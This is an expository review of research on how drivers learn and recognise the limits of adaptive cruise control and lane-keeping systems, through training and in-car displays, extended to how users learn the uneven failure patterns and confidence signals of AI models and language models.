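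Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) also found that information based on owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over, according to Zhang, Kim and Brennan's summary. In a study by Victor and colleagues (2018), some drivers crashed with their eyes on the road even though they had received instructions. Watching the road does little to help a driver who expects the car to brake and waits for it to do so.

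### Why the results differ

The Iowa and Pennsylvania results differ mainly on whether knowledge makes drivers act sooner. Even in Iowa, the well-informed drivers were no more likely than the others to switch off the cruise control in two of the three events where it failed to detect something. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the difference in timing.

| | Gaspar and colleagues | Zhang, Kim and Brennan, first experiment | Zhang, Kim and Brennan, second experiment |
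|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 78 in two groups | 60 in three groups | 60 in four groups |
| Basis for grouping | Existing knowledge | Chance | Chance |
| What the least-trained group learned | Controls | Controls and limits | Controls and limits |
| Average knowledge scores after training | 66% and 93% | 82%, 86% and 91% for cruise control | 85%, 86%, 87% and 93% for cruise control |
| System failures | Three events | None | One scenario |

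The Pennsylvania experiments had no untrained group, so they compared one kind of training with another. The highest and lowest scores for cruise control were only eight or nine percentage points apart, while the gap in Iowa was 27 points overall and 45 on limits. A first lesson on limits may bring most of the benefit, and all the Pennsylvania drivers had that lesson. This would explain why the extra training made no difference, but neither team tested the idea.

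The Pennsylvania experiments could also have missed a modest improvement. In the first, each group of 20 drivers made about 160 decisions. Treating these as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 160) ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points. Decisions by the same driver are probably related, so the true margin is likely to be wider.

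The kind of event may also matter. In Iowa, the car sped up towards a motorcycle, so drivers could see that something was wrong. In the first Pennsylvania experiment, the systems kept working even in conditions where a real one might fail. A few participants said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw no sign of failure. The second experiment included one real failure, but the result is inconclusive because 90% of drivers responded correctly, leaving little room for better training to help. Zhang, Kim and Brennan call for experiments with simulated failures.

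The instructions also differed. In Pennsylvania, the researchers told everyone to switch the system off at a limit and reminded them before each scenario to use it appropriately. This may have made every group think about limits, even people who would not have done so on an ordinary trip. Nobody in these experiments drove without the reminders, so their effect is unknown.

All these explanations assume that knowing the limits helped the drivers in Iowa. If the well-informed drivers did better because of their experience rather than their knowledge, there may be no disagreement to explain. To find out, researchers could teach the limits to a random half of a group of new users, teach the other half only the controls, and test everyone on the events used in Iowa.

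### Recognising a limit on the road

Drivers can know a rule without recognising when it applies. In the second Pennsylvania experiment, drivers averaged about 90% on the test on lane-keeping assistance after training. But when a vehicle in front blocked their view of a lane marking, only 10 of 60 responded correctly. They might have known that the system needs visible markings and still not noticed that one was hidden, because a vehicle ahead is an ordinary sight.

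Reaction times also suggest that drivers have trouble recognising less obvious limits. In heavy traffic, drivers who made the correct decision did so on average within about a second of the traffic coming into view, and often before the point from which reaction time was measured. In the dark tunnel, each group averaged between 9 and 14 seconds. These drivers had just learned that the cruise control is unreliable in poor light, but nothing in the tunnel forced them to act.

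Zhang, Kim and Brennan therefore recommend training people to notice subtle changes on the road. Teaching the visible sign together with the response might help, for example by telling drivers to take over the steering when they can no longer see both lane markings. The experiments did not compare this with teaching general facts about cameras and sensors.

Knowing the limits of adaptive cruise control might also help drivers avoid having to take over quickly on a bend, because they can switch it off before a winding road. Gaspar and colleagues cite a study by Dickie and Boyle (2009) in which drivers who were unaware or unsure of these limits used the system more often on curvy roads than drivers who knew them. This does not prove that the knowledge changed their behaviour, since cautious people may both read the warnings and avoid risky uses.

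The simulator experiments mostly left out this kind of planning. In Iowa, drivers had to set the cruise control and, after an event, turn it back on when they felt comfortable. In Pennsylvania, drivers began each scenario by switching on a particular system. Both procedures help researchers compare drivers under the same conditions, but they could understate the value of knowing a system's limits, since on a real trip a driver may choose not to use the system.

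### How drivers learn limits and forget them

Outside experiments, drivers may learn about their cars by skimming the manual, asking the dealer or driving. Beggiato and Krems compared drivers who had received correct, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) report in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* that this and other studies found that experience gave people a more realistic picture of the system, whatever they had believed at first.

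A wrong description can still do harm before experience corrects it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites Beggiato and Krems's work as evidence that trust may fall sharply when drivers run into a limit they did not expect. These drivers might then stop using the system even where it works well. On a real road, they could also crash the first time they encounter the limit.

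Drivers learn some limits from experience much better than others. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. According to Carney and colleagues, the drivers' understanding improved steeply in the first session and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 115 miles, but they seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered. Zhang, Guo and colleagues go further, saying that such limits tended to disappear from drivers' mental models.

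It can be reasonable to worry less about a limit after seeing the system cope with it. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that the cruise control misses half of all stopped vehicles or misses none. If it then slows down for five stopped vehicles in a row, the chance that it misses half falls to

(1/2)⁵ / ((1/2)⁵ + 1) = 1/33

or about 3%. But if the driver meets no stopped vehicles, the chance should remain at one half, however well everything else goes. A driver who becomes less worried in this case has either forgotten the limit or wrongly treated good performance on open roads as evidence about stopped vehicles. A reminder could help with the first problem. For the second, the driver would need to understand that uneventful trips say little about a situation that never came up.

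The owners in Moeckli and colleagues' study fit this pattern only loosely. Two of the eight least experienced owners knew that the system missed stopped vehicles, and none of the 16 more experienced owners did. The researchers had not tested anyone at the time of purchase, so the more experienced owners may never have known.

The more experienced owners nevertheless drove more safely. The least experienced group made all five of the most serious errors, either failing to respond to a warning or reacting too late to a stopped vehicle. Experience may therefore teach people to handle the car without teaching them all its limits. Trust also rose with experience, but the researchers saw no sign that it had made the drivers complacent.

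### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took a knowledge test six times over six months and reported each week how far they had driven and whether the car had done anything they did not understand. Their scores improved, mainly because they learned more about the system's limits. At the end, 30 of them drove in the Iowa simulator and faced several edge cases, but the other nine could not because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

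These owners' knowledge scores did not predict how they responded to the edge cases. As a group, however, they fell between the poorly informed and well-informed drivers from the earlier Iowa experiment in both knowledge and driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety took the combined data as support for a link between knowledge and driving. Thirty drivers may be too few to reveal a link within one group, especially if most of them knew similar amounts. The researchers also recruited the groups differently, which could account for some of the pattern.

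AAA (2022), the US motoring organisation, stressed that after six months of regular use the owners knew less than a comparison group. *CarAdvice* quotes it as saying that this group had received "short but extensive instruction". If this was the well-informed group from the earlier experiment, its members had already done well on a quiz before the lesson, so the comparison would not by itself show that a brief lesson is more effective than six months of driving.

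AAA was also concerned about a small group of owners who misunderstood the system but were very sure they understood it, according to CarAdvice's *Study shows drivers don't understand how radar cruise control works*. These drivers may be hard to reach because they have little reason to look for more information. The feedback in the first Pennsylvania experiment might suit them, because it showed people which of their answers were wrong.

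Encountering edge cases seems to be an important part of learning. Carney and colleagues cite a study by Novakazi and colleagues (2020), who combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12. They found that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them develop a suitable mental model. Owners in focus groups run by Jenness and colleagues (2019) also said that experimenting with the system and encountering real edge cases had helped them most. These accounts come from people who got through the edge cases safely, and people may misjudge what taught them.

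A simulator can offer the same experience without the danger. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues randomly assigned drivers to encounter either routine events only, such as slow vehicles ahead, or both routine events and rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. Each person drove four times, about a week apart, and answered questions about the system after each session. This design can separate the effect of encountering rare limits from the effect of driving more. But the experiment had only sixteen drivers, according to CarPro's *AAA Shares New Report on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups.

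### Short, targeted training

A practical course has to be short, because handing over a new car takes about 30 minutes, according to an industry estimate cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues. The researchers visited dealerships and found that these did not consistently teach buyers about automated features. Manuals are a poor substitute, because those the researchers reviewed, from 12 carmakers, used different names for the same system and gave different operating speeds for it.

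They then tested three kinds of training on 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. Twelve read owners' manuals, 12 read a summary on a tablet with pictures of situations in which the systems may fail, and 12 practised eight such situations in a simulator. The cruise control situations were a motorcycle, a car cutting in, hard braking by the car ahead and a stationary vehicle. Everyone took a knowledge test before the training, immediately after it and again within about a week, after a drive on real roads.

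All three groups improved. In the group that read manuals, scores rose by about 28 percentage points on true-or-false questions and about 49 on multiple-choice questions. Immediately after training, the tablet group had gained 18 points more than the manual group on the multiple-choice questions. By the last test this advantage was about 14 points and no longer statistically significant. The simulator group did no better than the manual group on multiple-choice questions and did worse on true-or-false ones immediately after training.

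That result is surprising, and an earlier study was more favourable to hands-on practice. Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) trained people to use a system that warns of a collision ahead. According to Zhang, Kim and Brennan, people who had both simulator practice and a manual understood the system better and behaved more safely than those who had only the manual. The two studies covered different systems and measured different things, so they do not show which kind of practice works best.

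On the road, the tablet group switched on adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often as the manual group, and lane-keeping assistance 1.40 times as often. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but the numbers do not establish that, because a driver who switches a system on more often may be turning it off before each difficult stretch or may just be using it more. The drive lasted about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, with a researcher in the car to help. It did not measure how drivers responded when a system reached a limit.

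A course's emphasis may matter as much as its format. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite work by Singer and colleagues (2024), in which training that stressed what a system can do made people overconfident even though the information was accurate. They also cite a 2019 comparison of manuals with multimedia training that found limited gains in knowledge and almost no change in driving.

The participants in their own experiment remembered most of what they had learned. In the manual group, scores on the last test were only about three points lower than immediately after training, for both kinds of question. But a week is short compared with the months or years an owner may drive before the cruise control fails to detect a stopped vehicle.

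## Displays and explanations that show a limit during operation

A driver who read a year ago the manual's warning about stopped vehicles has to remember it when one appears. A machine can make this easier by showing, while it runs, how close it is to a limit. The driver still has to notice and understand the display, but doesn't have to recall the manual.

Adaptive cruise control gives drivers few obvious signs that it is reaching a limit. When the car ahead brakes, the gap shrinks gradually, and the first changes may be too small to see. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tried to make these changes easier to notice by using ecological interface design, a method developed for complex systems such as process plants. The designer identifies the physical constraints that govern the process, then draws them in a form people can understand quickly.

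### One shape for the gap ahead

Seppelt and Lee's display shows a single yellow shape. Its position, height and width depend on the gap between the cars, the driver's speed and the speed of the car ahead.

The shape's vertical position depends on time headway, d/v, which is how long the driver's car would take to cover the gap. As headway falls, the shape moves down the screen. Its height depends on the inverse of the time to collision, (v − u)/d. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed. Its inverse is easier to draw because it is zero when the speeds match and rises steeply as a collision approaches. The shape's width depends on the closing speed, v − u.

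The table works through three separate moments for a car travelling at 30 m/s, with invented figures.

| Gap | Speed of car ahead | Time headway (position) | Inverse time to collision (height) | Closing speed (width) | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 | None |
| 54 m | 24 m/s | 1.8 s | 0.11 per second | 6 m/s | 0.03 g |
| 36 m | 15 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.42 per second | 15 m/s | 0.32 g |

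The last column, which the display does not show, gives the steady braking that would just prevent a collision if the car ahead held its speed. It is calculated as (v − u)²/2d and given as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The formula equals half the height times the width, so if the display used linear scales for both, the area of a triangle with those dimensions would grow in proportion to the braking needed.

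The shape is a downward-pointing triangle, like a "give way" sign, when the driver's car is closing on the car ahead or matching its speed. When the car ahead pulls away, the triangle becomes a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee intended to look harmless.

A fixed dashed line near the bottom of the screen marks the headway limit of about 1.5 seconds, and two others mark the cruise control's maximum braking of 0.28 g, about a third of what the car's brakes can do. If the shape extends past these two lines, the cruise control can't brake any harder and the driver has to supply the rest. Unlike the word HOLD in the Asiana cockpit, these lines show the consequence directly, although the driver still has to learn to read them.

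The display shows sensor trouble in two ways. As rain gets heavier, the shape fades from bright yellow to light grey. If the radar loses the car ahead, the shape freezes, then jumps to its correct position when the signal returns. A freeze is easy to miss because the shape also stays still when both cars are travelling steadily.

### The display in traffic and in rain

Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers in a simulator, assigning them at random to drive with or without it. Each person completed four 20-minute drives. In two drives they controlled their own speed, and in the other two they could switch the cruise control on and off. One drive of each kind included periods of heavy traffic, and the other periods of rain.

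The researchers told all the drivers about the 0.28 g braking limit and asked them to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. They pointed out the shapes and lines on the display but didn't explain what the lines meant, so the drivers had to work this out from experience.

Each drive with cruise control could include up to 44 failures, which occurred only while the cruise control was on. The failures grew worse and then milder during each period of traffic or rain. In traffic, the car ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to match. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for half a second to about five seconds, and the driver's car sped up towards 55 mph.

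In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often at every level of failure severity. They also reacted about equally fast to mild and severe failures, whereas drivers without the display reacted more slowly as the failures got worse. Drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none.

Seppelt and Lee reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.025), but that overstates the evidence from five collisions. If the groups were equally at risk and the collisions were independent, the chance that all five would fall in the same group is

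2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

or about 6%. The braking results are more convincing because they come from many more events.

Drivers with the display kept using the cruise control but braked more when it reached its limit. While it was working normally, drivers had it on about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, so general wariness doesn't easily explain these results. Some of the extra braking was probably unnecessary, since the mildest failures hardly changed the headway.

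The display did less to prevent late interventions. Seppelt and Lee classified 163 switches from cruise control to manual driving as safe or unsafe, based mainly on how much time the driver had left. With the display, 38 of 87 switches were safe (44%), and without it, 27 of 76 were (36%), but the difference was not significant. Each group made 49 unsafe switches. The display had its clearest effect in traffic, where drivers took over before the hardest braking nine times with the display and twice without it.

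In rain, the display did not significantly change how drivers responded to failures. Most drivers avoided using the cruise control in the rain, so they experienced few failures and braked in response only 46 times. They could see the rain and may not have needed a display to warn them. Seppelt and Lee also thought the fading colour had hidden the freezing, and suggested making the image coarser instead.

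A real car would fail far less often than 44 times in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee argue that the display could help more when failures are rare, because drivers without the display would come to rely on the system too heavily. But drivers might also stop looking at a display that seldom shows anything important.

### Continuous information or a warning

Many designers prefer to show information only when something needs attention, an approach called display-by-exception. They object to a continuous display mainly because it could distract drivers from the road. Seppelt and Lee reply that drivers who see the display in ordinary traffic learn what normal operation looks like, and can notice a change before a warning would sound.

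Their experiment offers some evidence against the distraction objection. While driving, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it. In traffic, the times were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds, a difference that was not quite significant. Drivers with the display were no less accurate and didn't brake more slowly, so the display seems to have made driving less demanding. However, because the questions were spoken, a driver could have answered quickly even while looking at the screen when they needed to watch the road.

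Seppelt and Lee concluded that "informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers". Their experiment could not establish this, because the comparison group had no display and no warning.

In a 2008 study for NHTSA, *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, Lee, McGehee and colleagues tested warnings on 60 drivers in a simulator that moved to reproduce the feel of braking. During a 35-minute drive, a recorded voice repeatedly asked drivers to press a button and count how often the digit 4 appeared on a screen. Pressing the button sometimes triggered a traffic event, so drivers were likely to be distracted when it began. Two events required more braking than the cruise control's maximum of 0.25 g. In one, the car ahead braked at 0.7 g, and in the other, it changed lanes to reveal a vehicle travelling at 20 mph.

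Four groups of 12 drivers used cruise control. Each group's warning was a visual icon with a sound, a vibrating seat, a brief pulse of the brakes, or all three. A fifth group drove without cruise control but had the icon and sound warning. In the two severe events, all five groups came about equally close to a collision. Only four crashes occurred, spread across the groups. Even distracted drivers using cruise control could therefore take over about as well as drivers who had been controlling their own speed.

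Drivers who received the sound, vibration and brake pulse together reacted more than 0.4 seconds later than those who received only the sound with the icon. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have perceived several separate signals instead of one. When the system gave a false collision warning, 57% of drivers braked unnecessarily.

The warnings may not have produced all of the benefit, because the cruise control began braking 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before each one and drivers could feel the car slow down. Lee and colleagues had no group that used cruise control without a warning, because industry standards already called for one. Neither experiment therefore compared a continuous display with a warning.

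In Moeckli and colleagues' study for NHTSA, 23 of the 24 existing owners responded to alerts when the cruise control exceeded its limits in a critical event.

A warning can still come after an attentive driver could have started to brake. In Lee and colleagues' severe lane-change event, it came 1.7 seconds after the car ahead began to move over, and a car at 65 mph covers about 49 metres in that time. When the car ahead simply brakes, the warning system has the advantage because people are slow to see the gap closing. A sound can also reach a driver who is looking away, but a shape on a screen may not, so a car could sensibly have both.

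Neither approach deals well with failures the machine doesn't detect. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Stanton and Young in which a sensor fault made the cruise control accelerate into the car ahead, no warning sounded, and more than a quarter of drivers failed to step in. They recommended research on giving drivers continuous information about how well the sensors are working. Seppelt and Lee tried this with fading colours, which did not help.

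Designers could also change the limit itself. Drivers tend to brake when headway or time to collision falls below a level they find acceptable. If the cruise control handed over control at that point, the need to intervene would be obvious without a special display. Pampel, Jamson and Hibberd (2020), in *ACC design for safety and fuel efficiency*, point out that this level may differ between drivers. A limit that feels natural to one driver could come too late for another.

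### Some limits learned, others missed

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a more elaborate display with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65. The simulated car combined adaptive cruise control with continuous steering, and returned some or all control to the driver when it reached a limit. One group had a basic display that showed which systems were on. The other group also saw a yellow cloud that became larger and turned red as a limit approached, with an icon and text giving the cause and what to do. Falling notes and jerks in the steering wheel signalled that the car had stopped steering. Before driving, both groups read a tutorial on the limits they would encounter.

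The drivers came back once a week for three weeks. The researchers compared the drivers' knowledge and driving in the first and last sessions, which used the same mix of events.

| Limit | Time the information was on the display | Did the fuller display improve knowledge of the limit? | Did it improve driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 seconds | Yes | No |
| Hard braking in a traffic jam | 8 seconds | Yes | No |
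| Dense fog | 3 seconds | No | Yes |
| Erased lane markings | 3 seconds | No | No |

The gains in knowledge were modest. On a question about whether the system could handle any bend, drivers with the fuller display averaged 6.2 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the others. On a question about whether the cruise control could always slow to match the car ahead, they averaged only 3.8, compared with 2.0. The display had a significant effect on only these two of the 12 questions, with p-values of about 0.03. If the display had no effect, twelve tests at the 5% level would still produce 0.6 false positives on average, so even these gains could be partly luck.

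Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that three seconds was too short for drivers to read and understand the information. This is plausible, but they did not vary the time separately from the event. Drivers also have to watch the road closely in fog. For erased markings, both groups already averaged about 7.4 on the main question after the first drive, so they had less room to improve.

In fog, drivers with the fuller display stayed about 0.30 metres from the centre of the lane after the system handed back control, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. But they didn't look at the instruments more often or learn more about the limit. Monsaingeon and colleagues think these drivers noticed the coloured cloud out of the corner of their eye and reacted without reading the text. In bends, they may have read the text and learned from it without steering any better. The researchers proposed this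 explanation after seeing the results, and the sounds and steering-wheel signals could also have caused the difference in fog.

Drivers also found that the fuller display took more effort to use, rating its workload 21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2 for the basic display. Seppelt and Lee's simpler shape had freed some of the driver's attention, so the amount and form of the information may matter more than whether it is continuous.

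In traffic jams, Monsaingeon and colleagues' display did not help drivers leave a larger gap. They contrast this with a later study by Seppelt and Lee, in which drivers had more time before a collision. Seppelt and Lee used a continuous sound, whereas the notes in Monsaingeon and colleagues' experiment played only after the automation had reached its limit. This suggests that continuous information helps more, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

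Dashboard images may not even make clear whether the driver or the car is in control. For *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,080 people who had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Each person saw one of 45 still images of a dashboard and answered questions about who was controlling the car. Different drawings of the lane and the gap ahead had no significant effect on the answers. More than 30% of people thought the car was in full control of speed and distance, and over 8% thought the driver was.

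A plain instruction worked better. When the image included an icon of hands on a steering wheel and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94% of people knew that they had to do so. With only the icon, 88% knew, and with neither, 82.5%. The survey's introduction had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel, so more than one in six people who saw neither had missed or forgotten an instruction given minutes earlier.

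Kim and colleagues' survey tested whether people understood their responsibilities, not whether they could recognise a limit. It also used still images, which can't show the movement that Seppelt and Lee's display uses to indicate that a situation is getting worse. Still, the survey suggests that if a limit calls for one simple action, the display should state that action in words.

### Explaining why a machine may err

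A display can also explain why a machine might be wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students decided whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

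Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation increased trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when these were unwarranted. Seppelt and Lee cite this work as evidence that explanations lead to more appropriate reliance, which is true when the aid is good and people would otherwise ignore it.

Suppose a person working alone makes 20 mistakes on 100 slides. Following an aid that makes 10 mistakes would halve the errors, while following one that makes 40 would double them. An explanation of an aid's mistakes that makes people rely more on both aids therefore helps with the first and does harm with the second. The explanation may reassure people because a mistake with a known cause looks like an exception rather than a possible sign that the aid is broken.

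Monsaingeon and colleagues found a similar rise in trust among drivers with the fuller display, by a median of one point on a ten-point scale between the first and last sessions. Trust did not change among the other drivers. Both groups used the same automation, so the extra trust did not come from better performance by the machine. The researchers see the rise as a benefit, since reassuring drivers could make the technology more acceptable to them. The benefit for safety is less clear, because drivers with the fuller display handled most of the limits no better than the others. The researchers asked about trust in the system as a whole, so their results don't show whether drivers came to trust it more on open roads, in sharp bends, or both.

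More information does not always raise trust. In Kim and colleagues' survey, neither the lane and gap drawings nor the hands-on-wheel instruction significantly affected trust by itself.

An explanation improves reliance only if it helps people tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. For example, a viewer who is told that a detection aid often mistakes tree shadows for people has a reason to recheck slides with shadows and accept the aid's answer on slides without them. Likewise, an AI model's stated confidence helps the user only if it is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

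## Learning the limits of AI models that fail unevenly

A carmaker can briefly list the main situations that adaptive cruise control handles poorly: stopped vehicles, hard braking, sharp bends and heavy rain. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, an AI model that produces text in reply to text and can attempt almost any task a user describes. People can't predict its failures from what they find difficult themselves, the same request can succeed one day and fail the next, and a new version may fail at different tasks from the old one.

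### Boundaries that people can learn

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had begun to measure what helps people learn when an AI system will fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) called the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They built a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI system called Marvin. A worker who accepted a recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

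The researchers set the true answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task itself. The only thing they could learn was when Marvin failed, for example on every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting Marvin's answers for small red circles, but kept accepting them for small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker realised that colour didn't matter.

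Workers earned less when Marvin's failures followed two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because more patterns were possible. Inconsistent failures could be even harder to learn. If Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in a pattern and never outside it, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. But if Marvin failed on 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to half.

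The payoffs may explain part of this result. When Marvin was 85% reliable outside the pattern, accepting its answer there earned an average of

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents when it never failed there, so workers gained less by learning the pattern. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest. Bansal and colleagues concluded that a slightly less accurate system can sometimes be the better choice if people can predict its failures more easily.

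### Updates that break what people have learned

In a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game to study updates. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got an update that only removed failures, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and they did better than workers who had no update. Others got an update that added failures on objects Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than workers who had no update because they had to learn a new pattern.

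The paper gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are elderly and that checking a prediction always reveals any error in it. The old version makes 50 errors, all among the 700 younger patients, so the doctor checks those 700 predictions and accepts the rest. The new version makes 20 errors, all among the elderly.

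| | Errors by the AI system | Predictions the doctor checks | Errors the doctor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 700 | 0 |
| New version, doctor unaware of the change | 20 | 700 | 20 |
| New version, doctor aware of the change | 20 | 300 | 0 |

The update removes 60% of the system's errors, but a doctor who doesn't know about it goes from missing no errors to missing 20, and makes 700 checks where there are no errors to find. A doctor who knows about the update misses no errors and makes 400 fewer checks than before.

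Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 930/950, or about 98%. That is high, but the score counts all cases equally, and a new error does more harm where the user has stopped checking. If the new version's 20 errors had all been among the younger patients, the doctor would have caught them without knowing about the update.

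The researchers also trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay loans. They trained each model first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the predictions, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate the usual disruption. Developers can reduce disruption by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. The researchers found that this could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but that achieving high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

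### Failures that do not follow human difficulty

People expect a colleague who can solve a hard problem to manage an easy one, but that expectation is only a rough guide to a language model's abilities. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong.

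Models can also miss answers that most people find. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles whose answers are words that fit certain spelling rules. About 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. They also did badly on other words with doubled consonants, a pattern users would be unlikely to guess.

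The same mismatch appears in more practical work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of research on using AI to mark short answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well models would do. Human markers tend to disagree when a question or marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas a model may have trouble with children's spelling. A school that let a model mark only the questions on which its teachers' marks agreed could therefore still be giving it questions it marks badly.

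How natural a question sounds also doesn't help predict how difficult models will find it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on questions that contained a commonsense trap, such as an unstated requirement (to wash a car at a car wash, you have to bring the car). The correlation between how natural a question sounded and how difficult the models found it was −0.06, or practically zero.

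Researchers often call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in wording, formatting or text length can turn a success into a failure, and that users cannot see the weak spots at first. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical requests can produce different answers. A few successes therefore don't show that a model is reliable, just as a few good trips in the rain don't show that a cruise control is reliable if it loses the car ahead only on some wet trips. Marvin's users had the most trouble when failures were common in one kind of case but possible in every kind, and language models may well fail this way.

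Puzzles and trap questions probably exaggerate the problem, since researchers often choose them to expose odd failures. A user who gives a model the same kind of report to summarise every week may find its mistakes much easier to predict.

### What people infer from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this can make a better model do worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limit gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user of the second model might reasonably assume that it can do all three. If this user asks equal numbers of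 each kind of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

The researchers then studied how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. The changes people did make were fairly regular, and BERT, a small language model, learned to predict many of them. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

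Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of human expectations to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, because people would have trusted it on questions it got wrong.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 was still ahead when a wrong answer counted nine times as much as a right one. The models are also old, and people's expectations may have changed since. The individual examples are more persuasive. In one, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match and then failed on an almost identical question. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the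 second question right.

### What a model conveys about its own confidence

A model with an irregular error boundary would be easier to supervise if it signalled when an answer was doubtful. It can do this in words, such as "I am not sure", or with a percentage. Developers can also measure the probability the model assigns internally to an answer, but users normally see only the text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal probabilities that models assigned to their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which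 would be 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while the readers scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Expressions of doubt made readers less confident, as they should. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who takes a long, detailed answer as a sign of reliability may therefore choose poorly which answers to check.

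When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers judged the answers more accurately. They were reanalysing existing responses, so they did not test an assistant that chose its wording this way. The better judgements also did not lead to better answers. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overrode a model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert. The models are now old, and the researchers chose to include many questions on which the models were unsure.

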